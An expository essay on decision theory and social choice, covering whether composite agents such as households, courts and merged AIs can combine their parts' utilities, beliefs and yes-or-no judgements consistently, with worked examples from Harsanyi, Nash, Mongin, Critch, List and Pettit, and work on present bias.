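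No choice of weights can give a fair toss a higher expected total than both of its outcomes, because its expected total is the average of theirs. Someone who finds the two outcomes equally good but prefers the toss must therefore reject lottery independence for the whole. Suppose we mix each outcome, at even odds, with giving the kidney to the second patient. The first mixture is the fair toss, and the second gives the second patient the kidney for certain. Since the two outcomes are equally good, lottery independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good too.

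Harsanyi replied that a society should be at least as rational as its members, so it should accept the same axioms. A whole that prefers a toss to either outcome also faces a practical problem. If it still has that preference after the coin lands, it will want to toss again, unless it treats the first toss as having settled the matter.

Another reply is that receiving a kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism. This could make the toss better, but only if at least one patient cares how the decision was made. If neither does, Harsanyi's condition requires the whole to ignore the difference too.

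People who care about equal outcomes rather than equal chances may reject that condition instead. For example, the household might prefer the toss between a town with everything and a town with nothing, because neither adult would be disappointed alone. It would then prefer one of two lotteries that each adult finds equally good. It could still maximise expected utility, but its utility would no longer be a weighted sum of theirs.

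These objections are much stronger for patients and households than for one person's motives. If the woman always chooses comfort over money, she may be choosing badly, but she isn't denying anyone a fair chance.

### Dividing a cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives an example in which Alice and Bob want to merge into one expected-utility maximiser. Each has utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. No choice of weights on their utilities makes the merged agent prefer an even split. If it gives Alice's utility more weight, she gets all the cake, and if it gives Bob's more weight, he does. With equal weights, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so even a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them.

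Most of this trouble disappears if each extra slice is worth less than the last. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their share. With equal weights, an even split gives a total utility of about 1.41, compared with 1 if one person gets the whole cake. Doubling Alice's weight gives her four fifths of the cake instead of all of it.

A weighted sum can also work well when utility is proportional to cake, if it is sometimes easier to bake for one person than for the other. Suppose that on half of all days the ingredients make either two cakes that Alice likes or one that Bob likes, and on the other days the numbers are reversed. With equal weights, the merged agent always bakes for whoever can have two cakes, so Alice and Bob each average one cake a day. If they split the ingredients equally every day, each would average only three quarters of a cake. If one of them were usually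 easier to bake for, they could negotiate different weights.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agency, prefers to multiply the parts' expected utilities instead of adding them, as part of an approach he calls geometric rationality. If Alice and Bob toss a coin for a whole cake, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. Giving the cake to either of them for certain makes the product zero, so the whole prefers the toss to either outcome. It still respects unanimous preferences but violates lottery independence. Garrabrant accepts this violation, arguing that rational agents should be able to commit to fairness through prior agreements, including hypothetical ones.

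The mathematician John Nash had used such a product in 1950 in his theory of bargaining. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome or lottery that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. It follows from four conditions:

- No available alternative is better for everyone.
- Parties in symmetrical positions gain equally.
- Changing the zero point or unit of anyone's utility scale makes no difference.
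- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result.

Suppose that if the woman's parts fail to agree, each gets utility 0, the same as from its worst job. Each job is the worst for some part, so the product of the parts' utilities is zero for every job. The Nash solution is a lottery with about a 31 per cent chance of A, 46 per cent of B and 23 per cent of C. It gives comfort, money and standing expected utilities of about 0.59, 0.50 and 0.38. Doubling standing's scale doubles the product for every lottery, so the solution stays the same, whereas the same change completely reversed the ranking given by the unweighted sum.

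The Nash solution avoids comparing the parts' scales, but it requires a disagreement point. Suppose disagreement would leave the woman unemployed, with a utility of −0.5 for every part. If she ranks only the certain jobs by the product of gains, B comes first with 0.825, then A with 0.75 and C with 0.525. If unemployment instead has a utility of −2 for money, A comes first with 3, while B and C tie at 1.65. Money now has more to lose from disagreement, and the woman no longer chooses its favourite job, B. Her ranking of A and B therefore depends on how bad unemployment would be, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

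A household may have a natural disagreement point, since the two adults could live apart if they failed to agree. It is much harder to identify one for a single agent's desires for comfort and money, because those desires can't separate.

If lotteries are available, any outcome that can't be improved for every part at once maximises some weighted sum of the parts' utilities, and this includes the outcome that maximises Nash's product. The woman's Nash lottery maximises the sum with weights of 30, 35 and 46, but so does every other lottery over the three jobs, so the sum gives her no reason to choose it over the others. When Alice and Bob have square-root utilities, only an even split maximises the sum with equal weights, and it also maximises Nash's product.

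The two methods can still differ when there are many decisions. If Alice and Bob bargained separately each day over the ingredients, with no cake for either if they disagreed, Nash's solution would split the ingredients equally, and each would average three quarters of a cake. If they bargained once over a plan for all days, Nash's solution would give each day's ingredients to whoever could get two cakes from them. Each would then average one cake, and together they would act like an expected-utility maximiser that weights them equally. Both do better on average under the single agreement, but every day one of them gets no cake and would gain by renegotiating.

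## What if the parts also disagree about the facts?

Harsanyi's theorem applies to parts that agree about the probability of every outcome and differ only in what they want. Members of a household or a committee often disagree about both. When the parts differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the whole generally can't maximise expected utility and also respect the parts' unanimous preferences, unless one part dictates the whole's beliefs or values.

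### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose Ruth and Tom are deciding whether to buy a house in a village where a railway station may open. Ruth commutes, so the house has utility 1 for her if the station opens and −3 if it doesn't. Tom wants quiet, so for him it has utility −3 if the station opens and 1 if it doesn't. Staying where they are has utility 0 for both. Ruth puts the chance of the station opening at 90 per cent, and Tom puts it at 10 per cent.

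Ruth's expected utility from buying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. Tom's is also 0.6, because he is just as confident that the station won't open. Both therefore want to buy, but only because each expects the other to be the one who is badly disappointed. If they buy, one of them gets 1 and the other gets −3, whether or not the station opens. The sum is −2 either way, so a household that adds their utilities with equal weights refuses the house, however likely it thinks the station is.

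Changing the weights can justify buying only if the household favours one person in both its probability and its weights. If its probability for the station is between a quarter and three quarters, buying has a negative expected total whatever the weights. If it adopts Ruth's 90 per cent, it must also give her utility more than four and a third times the weight of Tom's for the expected total to be positive.

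### Why no compromise works

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered groups that settle their beliefs and their values separately and then maximise expected utility. They imposed four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
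- If all members have the same beliefs, the group has them too.
- The group never chooses an option if every member, by their own beliefs and values, would be better off with another.

They proved that only procedures in which one member dictates the group's beliefs meet all four. Separation matters here because a procedure that gives the station a 50 per cent chance must do so whatever Ruth and Tom want, even when both want the house.

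In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem that doesn't require the whole to form its beliefs and values separately. It assumes that the parts and the whole all maximise expected utility, each with its own probabilities. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, say the result shows that, without a dictator, the Pareto condition is essentially incompatible with differences in belief. If the whole must share only the strict preferences that all its parts share, the theorem allows some form of dictatorship over its probabilities or its utilities. No such whole can exist under a stronger Pareto condition, which requires it to share a part's strict preference whenever no other part has the opposite preference. Both results need some technical assumptions, chiefly that the parts differ enough in their beliefs and values.

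Ruth and Tom's household shows why. They agree about the odds of some gambles, such as coin tosses, and Harsanyi's argument still applies to those, so the household's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Now suppose a bet affects only Ruth, who gains 1 if the station opens and loses 3 if it doesn't. Ruth wants the bet and Tom doesn't mind, so under the stronger condition the household must want it too, which means it must put the chance of the station opening above three quarters. But if another bet affects only Tom, who gains 1 if the station doesn't open and loses 3 if it does, the same reasoning requires the household to put that chance below one quarter.

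The household would have to use Ruth's probabilities for Ruth's interests and Tom's for Tom's, but an expected-utility maximiser has only one set of probabilities. Under the weaker condition, the household can avoid this conflict by giving Tom's utility no weight and taking all its beliefs from Ruth.

### Should unanimity bind?

Mongin blamed the Pareto condition. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. He argued that a preference alone gives an observer no reason to rank one option above another. Only the reasons behind it can do that, and if those reasons conflict, the observer needs a way to choose between them, which the Pareto condition doesn't provide.

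In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect and hope that the bridge will sweep away the country's traditional way of life. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin thought an international organisation shouldn't use this agreement to justify funding the bridge. He didn't conclude that it should refuse the funding, since conflicting reasons don't support the opposite preference either.

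Such cases are common in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed. If two agents have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

Mongin applied the same argument to cases without any uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't. Here the argument seems to go too far, because many good compromises involve each side accepting something it dislikes to get something it wants, and we usually think their agreement counts for something. Both groups would get what they expected from the bridge, whereas either Ruth or Tom won't get what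 they expected from the house. So the case against the Pareto condition is stronger when the parts disagree about the facts.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) kept the condition only for cases without such disagreement. Their example is a duel between two men. Each gives winning a utility of 1, losing −5 and not fighting 0, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both want to fight. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by the men's agreement, though they don't claim that it shouldn't take place.

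Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to options for which all the parts agree on the probability of every outcome. If every part is indifferent between two such options, the whole must be too. They proved that this condition holds if and only if the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. As in Harsanyi's theorem, ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

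The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to gambles whose odds nobody disputes. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition only covers cases where the parts' beliefs agree. The proof starts with an event to which every part gives a probability of one half. Every part is therefore indifferent between getting the better of two outcomes if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't. The whole must be indifferent too, so it must give the event the same probability. From this, Gilboa and colleagues show that the whole's probability for any event must be a weighted average of the parts' probabilities. With equal weights, Ruth and Tom's household puts the chance of a station at 50 per cent and refuses the house.

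But even when the parts agree about a probability, the whole may have reason to reject it. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, then put it back. Each estimates the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball puts the chance at 10 per cent, because the other person would also need to have drawn one, while someone who didn't puts it at 90 per cent. If both report 10 per cent, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls and that the number is certainly even, yet averaging their reports gives 10 per cent. This problem disappears if the two people hear each other's reports, because each can then make the same inference as the observer. Averaging is therefore safer after the parts have shared what they know.

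The parts may also agree about a probability because they disagree about something else. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) gives the example of people who all believe that Brexit harms the British economy. Some think the government's advisers said so and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. This would count as real agreement under the restricted condition, so Dietrich applies the Pareto condition only when the parts agree about every probability.

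All these proposals assume that we can tell what the parts believe. Dietrich points out that we can't infer this from preferences alone unless we assume that each part values an outcome equally in every state of the world. Without that assumption, Tom's wish to buy the house might not show that he expects no station. Some theorists respond by searching more carefully for spurious agreement, while others reject the idea of spurious agreement and keep the full Pareto condition.

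### Two ways to average beliefs

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) describes two common ways to average the parts' beliefs when these are probabilities rather than yes-or-no judgements. A linear pool gives each possible state the weighted arithmetic mean of the parts' probabilities for it. A logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With two equally weighted parts, the logarithmic pool multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root and rescales.

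The two pools respond differently to evidence. In Dietrich's version of the duel, there are three possible states: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or they are equally strong but the second man has a better weapon. The first man wins only if he is stronger. The men then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed | First man stronger, after the evidence |
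|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man's beliefs | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Second man's beliefs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 or 0.72 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

The linear pool has two final values because the order of the steps matters. The pair get 0.83 if they pool their beliefs and then update on the evidence, but 0.72 if each man updates before they pool. The logarithmic pool gives 0.80 either way.

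This difference can change the decision. Dietrich gives the second man a utility of 0 for losing instead of −5, so the men's average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Fighting then has an expected utility of about 0.08 if the first man's probability of winning is 0.83, but −0.19 if it is 0.72. If the pair use the linear pool, they could plan to fight if the second man has no better weapon, then refuse to fight when they learn that he doesn't have one.

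The logarithmic pool avoids this because its ratio between the probabilities of the first two states depends only on the two men's ratios, which the evidence doesn't change. The linear pool's ratio also depends on how much probability each man gave the two states together, which was 0.9 for the first man and 0.3 for the second.

Dietrich proved that if there are at least three states, only one kind of rule meets four conditions. The whole must maximise expected utility, update on evidence in the standard way, respond smoothly to changes in the parts, and be indifferent between two options whenever the parts have identical beliefs and are all indifferent between them. That kind of rule takes a weighted sum of the parts' utilities and combines their beliefs in a logarithmic pool.

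But the logarithmic pool can depend on how finely we divide the states. Suppose two people each think there is a 50 per cent chance that a missing parcel is at the depot. One is sure that otherwise it's in the van, and the other is sure that otherwise it's with a neighbour. Each gives zero probability to the other's alternative, so a logarithmic pool rules out both and makes the depot certain. If they had only considered whether the parcel was at the depot, the logarithmic pool would have given the depot 50 per cent. A linear pool gives it 50 per cent in both cases.

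Pennock and Wellman report proofs that this trade-off is unavoidable. Among pools that preserve unanimous beliefs, only linear ones give the same result whether the parts merge states before or after pooling, and only logarithmic ones give the same result whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. The only pool with both properties is a dictatorship, which adopts the beliefs of a single part.

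### Weights that follow the evidence

The linear pool can also handle evidence consistently if its weights change. The first man gave the evidence a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3. If they start with equal weights and we multiply each man's weight by the probability he gave the evidence, the weights become 3 to 1. The weighted average of their updated beliefs is then 0.83, the same as if they had pooled first and then updated. To calculate the new weights, we need to know what the men believed before the evidence, not just what they believe now.

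In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that joint plans require the same change in the weights on the parts' utilities. Critch imagines two parties building a machine to act for them both. They agree in advance on a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by their own beliefs and utilities.

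Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the machine always maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated using that party's own beliefs. In this sum, each party's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability that party gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. If two parties start with equal weights and gave the first observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the weights become 3 to 1. If they gave the next observation probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, the weights become 3 to 2.

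The proof starts from the fact that, before the machine observes anything, a Pareto-optimal policy must maximise some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. Each party's expected utility is itself a sum, over the possible observations, of the probability the party gives each observation times the utility it expects afterwards. So when the machine plans for a particular observation, it weights each party's utility by that party's starting weight times the probability the party gave that observation. Each party expects to lose little by giving up influence in situations it doesn't expect to occur. If the parties agree about all the probabilities, the ratio between their weights never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

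Suppose Ruth and Tom reserve the house and can cancel once they know whether the station will open. With fixed equal weights, they would cancel either way. With weights that follow the evidence, Ruth's utility counts nine times as much as Tom's if the station opens, so the weighted total for buying is 9 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 6. If the station doesn't open, the weights are reversed and the total is again 6. They buy in both cases, so before they find out about the station, each has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0 from cancelling.

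In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob each get utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it's red and Bob gets it if it's green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

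No fixed weights can give both of them 27. A machine with fixed weights that sum to 1 gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives her all of it if her weight is above two thirds. At exactly one third, the machine could use the colour to choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice would never get more than half.

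### A plan without a fixed utility function

After seeing a red cake, the machine gives Alice's utility nine times as much weight as Bob's, and after seeing a green one it does the reverse. No single utility function over ways of dividing the cake describes both choices, even though Alice's and Bob's utilities haven't changed. An observer who didn't know about their agreement might think the machine's tastes depended on the colour of the cake.

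We could give the machine one utility function by letting it depend on the colour as well as on who gets the cake, but neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour.

Critch also shows that the same policy is optimal for a single agent who is uncertain about a made-up fact. Either Alice's beliefs describe the world and her utility is the right one to maximise, or the same is true of Bob's. The starting weights are the agent's initial probabilities for these two possibilities. It updates them on evidence, so it treats the colour of the cake as evidence about whose utility to maximise. Critch suggests that people who feel they have answered a moral question by observing the world may be doing something similar. The machine is consistent over time even though its priorities change, because it is carrying out a plan that was optimal for this imaginary agent from the start.

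Whether the lack of a fixed utility function is a defect depends on what the composite is for. If it is meant to serve its parts according to their own beliefs and values, fixed weights are worse, because they rule out bets that every part wants to make. But the cake agreement gives a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake gives 40. Alice and Bob prefer the agreement only because they disagree about the colour, so their unanimity is spurious in Mongin's sense. A composite that followed the rule of Gilboa and colleagues with equal weights would split the cake. That seems right for a judge or adviser deciding what is best for both of them, but it's harder to justify for a machine they built to carry out their agreement.

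The case for changing the weights also depends on each part knowing what the other believes and still disagreeing. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that this can't happen if the parts started with the same probabilities and their current ones are common knowledge. If the disagreement comes from private information, as in the urn example, the parts may do better by sharing what they know before they bet. Critch suggests that one part might accept a lower weight in exchange for information.

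Even when their disagreement is real, the parts may not want to bet so much of their influence on it. If one part gave each of ten observations a probability of 0.9 and the other gave each 0.3, weights that started equal become 59,049 to 1. The composite then serves almost only the part that predicted better, although predicting well doesn't make a part's wishes more important. The other part accepted this risk in advance, but would now gain by renegotiating. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such agreements can help only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

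## Can the whole hold consistent judgements when its parts do?

Ruth and Tom disagreed about a probability, but many composites have to answer yes-or-no questions. A court must decide whether a contract was valid, and a hiring committee whether a candidate can teach. Their preferences about what to do depend on the answers. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked whether a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgements on several connected questions into one consistent set.

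### Three judges

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes her liable if and only if she had a valid contract forbidding a certain action (p) and she took that action (q). Finding her liable therefore means accepting "p and q".

| | p: valid contract | q: took the action | "p and q": liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
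| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. A court that followed the majority on every question would rule that a valid contract forbade the action, that the defendant took that action, and that she isn't liable.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Poisson seems to have found a similar one in 1837. Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that needs a common position on connected questions.

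Averaging the judgements would avoid this inconsistency. If we treat each yes as a probability of 1 and each no as 0, a linear pool with equal weights assigns 2/3 to p, 2/3 to q and 1/3 to "p and q", which are coherent probabilities. The inconsistency appears only when the court converts each probability into a yes or a no according to whether it is above 1/2.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. They assume that each part accepts every proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the other propositions it accepts. They then place three conditions on the aggregation rule:

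- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every profile of such judgements.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the parts exchange their sets of judgements.
- Systematicity: the whole's judgement on a proposition depends only on which parts accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

If there are at least two parts and the questions include p, q and "p and q", no rule that meets these conditions always makes the whole as rational as its parts.

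The judges' example gives most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same answer. Here p, q and the negation of "p and q" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Accepting none is also inconsistent, because the court would then have to accept "p and q" while rejecting p.

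For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts both p and q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still holds. With an even number of judges, half can accept "p and q" while half reject it, and the court must then either accept both "p and q" and its negation or accept neither.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question. It combines a form of independence with neutrality, which forbids the whole from treating propositions differently because of their content. A court has an obvious reason to treat them differently, since liability depends on the contract and the action.

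### How Arrow's theorem follows

Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, strengthened this result by dropping anonymity. For a wide range of connected propositions, including the court's, only two kinds of rule satisfy systematicity and universal domain and always give complete and consistent judgements. Either the whole always copies one part, or it always accepts exactly what one part rejects. The court can't use the second kind, because reversing the second judge's answers would produce "no valid contract, but liable".

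The second theorem weakens systematicity to independence. The whole's judgement on a proposition must still depend only on the parts' judgements on that proposition, but the rule can differ from one proposition to another. The theorem also adds unanimity, which requires the whole to accept any proposition that every part accepts. Only dictatorship then satisfies all the conditions, but the propositions must be more closely connected than in the first theorem.

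One proposition leads to another if, given some background propositions, accepting the first forces us to accept the second. The background must be compatible with accepting the first and, separately, with rejecting the second. The theorem requires a chain of such links from every proposition to every other, along with a technical condition. A group of parts that can settle one proposition can then settle the others along the chain. Suppose a group can settle the first proposition, and every part accepts the background. The whole must then accept the second proposition whenever the group does, even if all the other parts reject it.

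The court's propositions aren't connected in this way, since no chain leads from a denial to an affirmation. The court could accept each of p, q and "p and q" only when all three judges accept it, and otherwise accept its negation. This rule is always consistent and has no dictator, although any judge can block a finding of liability. It is a counterexample to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that the second theorem covers the court's propositions.

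Preferences do have the required connections. We can write the three job rankings as judgements about which job is better:

| | A is better than B | B is better than C | C is better than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | yes | yes | no |
| Money | no | yes | yes |
| Standing | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Since "better than" is transitive, the three propositions are inconsistent, yet a majority accepts each one. The woman's cycle is therefore another case of consistent parts producing an inconsistent whole.

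For rankings without ties, Arrow's theorem follows from the second theorem. A complete and consistent set of judgements about which option is better is an ordering. Independence for judgements becomes Arrow's independence, and unanimity becomes the Pareto condition. With three or more options, chains of implications connect every comparison to every other. For example, if B is better than C, then "A is better than B" implies "A is better than C". This inference is the field expansion step in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

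Dietrich and List point out that allowing ties gives only a slightly weaker form of Arrow's theorem. They also suspect that the theorems about judgements would be hard to derive from theorems about preferences, because it isn't clear what the options would be. Options must exclude each other, but propositions such as p and q can both be true.

### Which questions to settle first

Some remedies resemble those for rankings. Majority voting is consistent if the number of parts is odd and they can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle part on everything. The three judges can't be lined up this way, because each disagrees with the other two about one question and so would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

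A group can also require more votes. With three questions, it is guaranteed to be consistent if it accepts a proposition only when more than two thirds of the parts support it. A five-of-seven rule works here for the same reason it prevents cycles among three options. No judge can consistently accept all of p, q and the negation of "p and q", just as no ranking can contain every step of a cycle. But some questions may then get no answer, and a court can't leave the verdict open.

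The most practical remedy is to treat some questions as premises. The court votes on p and on q, then derives its verdict from the results instead of voting on liability. It finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think she isn't. Alternatively, the court could vote only on liability and take no collective position on the reasons, in which case it would find her not liable.

The premise-based procedure is one case of a more general method, in which a group settles its questions in a fixed order and lets earlier answers limit later ones. If the court votes on liability first and then on the contract, it finds that the defendant isn't liable and that the contract was valid. It must then find that she didn't take the action, although two judges think she did. If it votes on liability and then on the action, it must find that she had no valid contract. Both orders give consistent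 judgements, but each overrules a majority on the last question.

A group can't always tell from the questions themselves which should take priority, because, as List and Pettit observe, one person's premise may be another's conclusion. In their example, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, it has to decide in light of those promises or revise them. If it lets the promises stand, the earlier judgements take priority because they were made first.

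### Overruling everyone

In the court, one judge agreed with the premise-based verdict. At least one judge always will when there are two premises, because any two majorities share a member. With three premises, the whole can accept a conclusion that every part rejects. List and Pettit describe a worker-owned company deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. A worker supports the plan only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

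| | Serious danger | Effective guard | Bearable loss | Forgo the pay rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | yes | no | yes | no |
| Second worker | no | yes | yes | no |
| Third worker | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the company votes on the premises, it forgoes the pay rise, although all three workers oppose forgoing it. The procedure therefore violates the unanimity condition as well as independence.

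This is less absurd than it sounds, because the workers reject the plan for different reasons, and each thinks the other two workers' objections are mistaken. Their agreement resembles what Mongin called spurious unanimity. If the workers are more often right than wrong about the danger and the guard, there is a good case for trusting the majority on both.

The case for premise-based voting is weaker for the third premise. The first two workers may know as much about electricity as the third worker, but they probably don't know more about whether the third worker can afford to lose the money. Premise-based voting is easier to defend when the premises are questions of fact than when they concern what each part can bear. The three owners could also vote unanimously the next day to take the pay rise after all.

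### A group as an agent in its own right

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit use these results to argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, such a group forms its attitudes from those of its members, who may authorise the group to represent them, act knowingly for its ends, or do both.

List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes and activities, so the group's attitudes can't differ unless something about the members does. But a rational group's judgement on a proposition generally can't depend only on what the members think of that proposition.

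The premise-based court's verdict depends on the judges' votes on p and q, so the same votes on liability can accompany opposite verdicts. Suppose the third judge had voted like the second, accepting p and rejecting q. The vote would still be two to one against liability, but only one judge would now accept q, so the court would find the defendant not liable instead of liable.

One objection is that this shows only that procedures have outputs. Anyone who knows the votes on p and q, and the rule for using them, can work out the verdict, so there seems to be no need for a further agent who believes it. List and Pettit note that groups must often believe what few of their members believe, and that a group's belief in one proposition must often depend on its members' attitudes to others. They conclude that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about individuals and can't be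 predicted from them. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this conclusion doesn't follow.

The court example supports the objection about prediction, because both facts are true of the court, but a clerk with a record of the votes could predict every verdict.

List and Pettit reply that a group's attitudes can depend entirely on its members without being reducible to the members' attitudes. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) adds an argument about explanation that he finds implicit in his book with Pettit. If we can't make sense of a group's behaviour without treating the group as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. Social scientists already explain the conduct of firms and states this way.

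The workers' company buys the guard because it has judged the danger serious, the guard effective and the loss bearable. No worker holds all three judgements, so this explanation doesn't describe any worker's reasoning. Another company could reach the same judgements through different votes, and it would buy the guard for the same reasons. A critic who explained each purchase only by who voted for what would miss what the two companies have in common.

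But the impossibility theorems don't show that the company is an agent. A consistent set of judgements can come from people who never act together, as in the pollster's summary of people born in the same year. List also requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the ability to act on both. A procedure for combining judgements can supply at most the first two.

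List argues that some AI systems can meet the same conditions. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware. His main concern is responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap, and that AI systems could also bear responsibility under certain conditions.

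Members' attitudes determine a group's attitudes, but designers and operators only influence those of an AI system. List acknowledges that no impossibility theorem supports the claim that an AI system's agency is irreducible to that of the people behind it. He thinks none is needed, because there is no reason to suppose that those people's attitudes determine the system's. The theorems would apply to a group of AI systems that combined their yes-or-no judgements, since the proofs don't depend on what the members are made of.

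## Do combined preferences stay the same over time?

A weighted sum of the sub-agents' utilities ranks the composite agent's options at any one moment. But a savings plan or a resolution to study takes time to carry out, and the composite agent may rank its options differently halfway through, even if no sub-agent's preferences have changed.

### Patient and impatient parts

Most people value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. The standard model gives an agent a discount factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the utility of a benefit by that factor once for every period of waiting. Suppose a couple share every benefit, get the same utility from it, and weight their utilities equally. One partner is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the other is impatient, with a factor of 0.5. The couple's discount factor for each period is the average of the two partners' factors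 for that period.

| | Now | Next period | Period five | Period six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient partner | 1 | 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.531 |
| Impatient partner | 1 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Couple | 1 | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.274 |

If the couple can have a benefit worth 10 now or one worth 12 next period, they take the 10, because 12 × 0.70 is only 8.4. If they can have 10 in period five or 12 in period six, they prefer the 12, which is worth 3.28 to them today, compared with 3.11 for the 10. But when period five arrives, the choice is again between 10 now and 12 next period, so if they still weight their utilities equally, they abandon their plan and take the 10. A trader could charge them to swap the 10 for the 12 and again to swap back, as in a money pump.

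Neither partner's preference has changed. The patient one would always wait a period for the 12, and the impatient one never would. At the start, the impatient partner hardly cares about benefits so far away. That partner loses 0.125 by waiting until period six, and the patient one gains 0.47. In period five, the impatient partner loses 4 from the same wait, and the patient one gains only 0.8.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) call this pattern present bias. They prove that any weighted sum of the parts' utilities is present-biased if the parts get the same utility from each benefit and at least two parts with positive weights have different discount factors. The further ahead the whole looks, the closer its discounting is to that of its most patient part.

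The reversals can be costly. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values together:

| Plan | Total value |
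|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table and makes the same plan, so it always plays, which is the worst of the four.

### Why an average discount factor fails

The couple could avoid reversals by using a constant discount factor of 0.7. They would then always take 10 now over 12 a period later, whatever the date. But this can lead them to refuse an option that both partners want. Suppose an option would give them 48 now, cost them 140 next period, and give them 100 the period after. The patient partner values this at 48 − 126 + 81 = 3, and the impatient one at 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, so both want it. With a discount factor of 0.7, the couple would value it at 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 and refuse.

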